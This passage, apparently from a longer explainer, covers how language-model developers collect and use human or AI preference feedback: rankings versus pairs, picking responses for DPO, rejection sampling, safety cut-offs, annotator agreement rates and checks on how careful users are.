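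Zhu and colleagues' more worrying result applies to both methods. In a case they constructed with four possible responses, always choosing the one with the highest estimated score falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however much data the developer collects. This happens because the estimated scores of responses that rarely appear in the data can be far too high. The remedy is to lower a response's score when there is little evidence about it. Penalizing the language model for straying far from its original behaviour, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, has a similar effect.

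*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* compared the losses on simulated robots in August 2026. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, replaced the human labellers and judged images by how close the robot was to finishing its task. Every method received four answers per round of training, and the researchers ran each method five times on each task. The table shows the average success rate.

| Feedback and loss | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
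|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparisons | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of three, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of three, split pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four, split pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of five, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of five, split pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

The researchers suggest that keeping the whole ranking can help, citing the result for pressing a button with rankings of five (26% against 7%). But this was the only significant difference in nine comparisons of the two losses, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Split pairs had the higher average in six of the nine.

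More surprisingly, rankings had no clear advantage over single pairs. A ranking of five images implies ten pairs, yet four such rankings per round did not reliably beat four paired comparisons. With only five runs the averages are very uncertain, so a real benefit could have gone unnoticed. The AI model may also have ranked five images less accurately than it compared two.

Developers have also built rankings from paired comparisons. SeqRank (Hwang and colleagues, 2023) compares each new clip of a robot with an earlier one, such as the best so far, and infers further preferences by assuming transitivity. LiRE (Choi and colleagues, 2024) inserts each new clip into a ranked list by comparing it with the clip in the middle, then continuing in the upper or lower half. Placing a clip in a list of 15 takes about four comparisons and establishes how it ranks against all 15.

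This makes each question easier than a long ranking, but early mistakes do more damage. If the first answer is wrong, the clip ends up in the wrong half of the list, and several inferred pairs are wrong too. Like ordinary rankings, these lists can't reveal circular preferences.

### Choosing the best and worst responses for DPO

Developers often create training pairs for DPO without human comparisons. A language model writes several responses to a request, and a reward model or another AI system scores them. Developers then keep the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and usually discard the rest.

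This resembles best-worst scaling, but it collects no new preferences. When Ana picks the best and worst of five responses, we learn which response she prefers in seven of the ten possible pairs. Here, the scores already rank all five responses, and the developer picks one pair for training. Any preferences in that pair come from whatever data trained the scoring system.

Meta used a related method, rejection sampling, to train Llama 2. It generated several responses to each request and trained the model to imitate only the one with the highest reward. The highest reward rises with the number of responses while the median stays the same, so there is more to gain from choosing the best of a larger sample.

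A larger sample also increases the chance that the winner's score is mistakenly high. In OpenAI's work on summaries, optimizing lightly for the reward model's scores improved the summaries, but with heavy optimization, higher scores eventually went with summaries that people liked less.

The main argument for using the two extremes is that their order is probably right. Evidence from close pairs supports this. Llama 2's reward model could barely predict which response people chose when the difference was negligible, and in Chen and colleagues' translation tests, adding near-ties to the training data made ordinary DPO worse.

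However, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became less effective as they generated more responses per request. Rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the average score worked better than rejecting the worst one. One likely reason is that the worst of many responses is so bad that the model learns little from avoiding it.

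This resembles the earlier result that a comparison between A and E carries only 56% as much information as an evenly matched one. That result favours the closest pairs when the analyst can average out random errors over many answers. But DPO typically uses each pair only a few times, and a wrong label trains the model towards the wrong preference. Pairs with a clear but not extreme difference are therefore a sensible default.

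### Each request is a separate block

In most language-model datasets, people compare responses only with other responses to the same request. The design is therefore disconnected, in the sense used earlier, because nothing links Ana's comparison of two poems to Ben's comparison of two pieces of code.

The reward model connects comparisons from different requests because it scores every text with the same network. If people prefer clear explanations on many requests, it will probably give clear explanations higher scores on new requests too. But this doesn't make scores comparable between requests. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that responses written by its labellers averaged zero, but this set only one zero point for the whole dataset and didn't solve the problem.

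The missing link between requests matters little when a developer only wants the best response to each one, but it matters more when one cut-off applies to them all. When training Llama 2, Meta replaced the helpfulness score with the safety score whenever the safety score was below 0.15. On Meta's test data, 89% of the responses below this cut-off were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it. Meta could check this because its annotators had also labelled responses as safe or unsafe, whereas comparisons alone would not have shown where to put the cut-off.

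People can also be asked to compare behavior from different situations. The clips that Christiano and colleagues showed people usually began from different states of the game or robot, which made the answers harder to interpret but linked the situations directly. Zhu and colleagues note that their results would also hold if people compared responses to different requests. People may not be able to do this well, since they would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a good piece of code.

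Leaderboards such as LMArena avoid the problem by treating the model, rather than the response, as the item being compared. The same model answers many requests, so comparisons on different requests can be combined to rank the models. This still leaves some pairs of models with little data. The 2026 study of LMArena's data kept only the five models with the most comparisons, which left 3,325 of the 140,000 comparisons. It found that broad categories of request did little to predict which of the five models people would prefer.

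### How often do annotators judge the same responses?

If only one person judges each pair, a developer can't tell whether others would agree. Ziegler and colleagues had five people answer 5% of their questions, which added about 20% to the number of answers. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge every pair.

Agreement rates for pairs and for choices among four options aren't directly comparable, because people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time on pairs and 25% of the time on four options. The last column below adjusts for this, so 0 means the agreement expected from guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The adjustment assumes that InstructGPT's agreement rate is for pairs.

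| Data | Who agreed | Agreement | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | Two researchers | 60% | 0.47 |
| | Researcher and labeller, cheerful text | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Researcher and labeller, Reddit summaries | 46% | 0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pairs | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Researcher and labeller | 77% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT, rankings | Two labellers | 73% | 0.45 |

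Researchers agreed with each other about equally often in the first two studies, once we adjust for chance, but labellers agreed with researchers much more often in the second. This suggests the improvement came less from the switch to pairs than from how OpenAI managed its labellers. In the second study, OpenAI gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and regularly told them how they were doing.

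Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.49 for the raw answers. They then kept the three most similar answers for each pair, removed the 10% of pairs where even these three differed widely, and left out another 22% whose average was close to zero. Agreement among the remaining answers was 0.88.

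The higher figure is mostly a result of the filtering, since they removed the answers and pairs on which people disagreed. This probably removed many careless answers, but may also have removed real differences in taste. A reward model trained on the remaining data learns nothing directly about the requests that divide people most.

Asking several people about each pair also means the same budget covers fewer pairs. In OpenAI's study of summaries, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, collecting three answers per pair instead of one would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points, before counting the benefit of more reliable labels. Repeating a small share of the questions, as Ziegler and colleagues did, costs much less and gives an estimate of overall agreement.

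It is hard to check how carefully annotators choose when they are ordinary users. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that a company can't make ChatGPT users answer the same question twice and can't slip in questions with known answers. They propose generating the two responses with different models, one better than the other. Attentive users might pick the better model's response 60% of the time, while users who click at random would pick it 50% of the time, so a user's record of choices gives a clue to how carefully she chooses.

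The clue is weak for any one person. If the two rates are 60% and 50%, the gap reaches two standard errors only after about 100 choices. The method also works best if attentive users share roughly the same preference between the models. Someone who carefully chooses the weaker model's answers because they are shorter would look careless, and the company might discard her choices.
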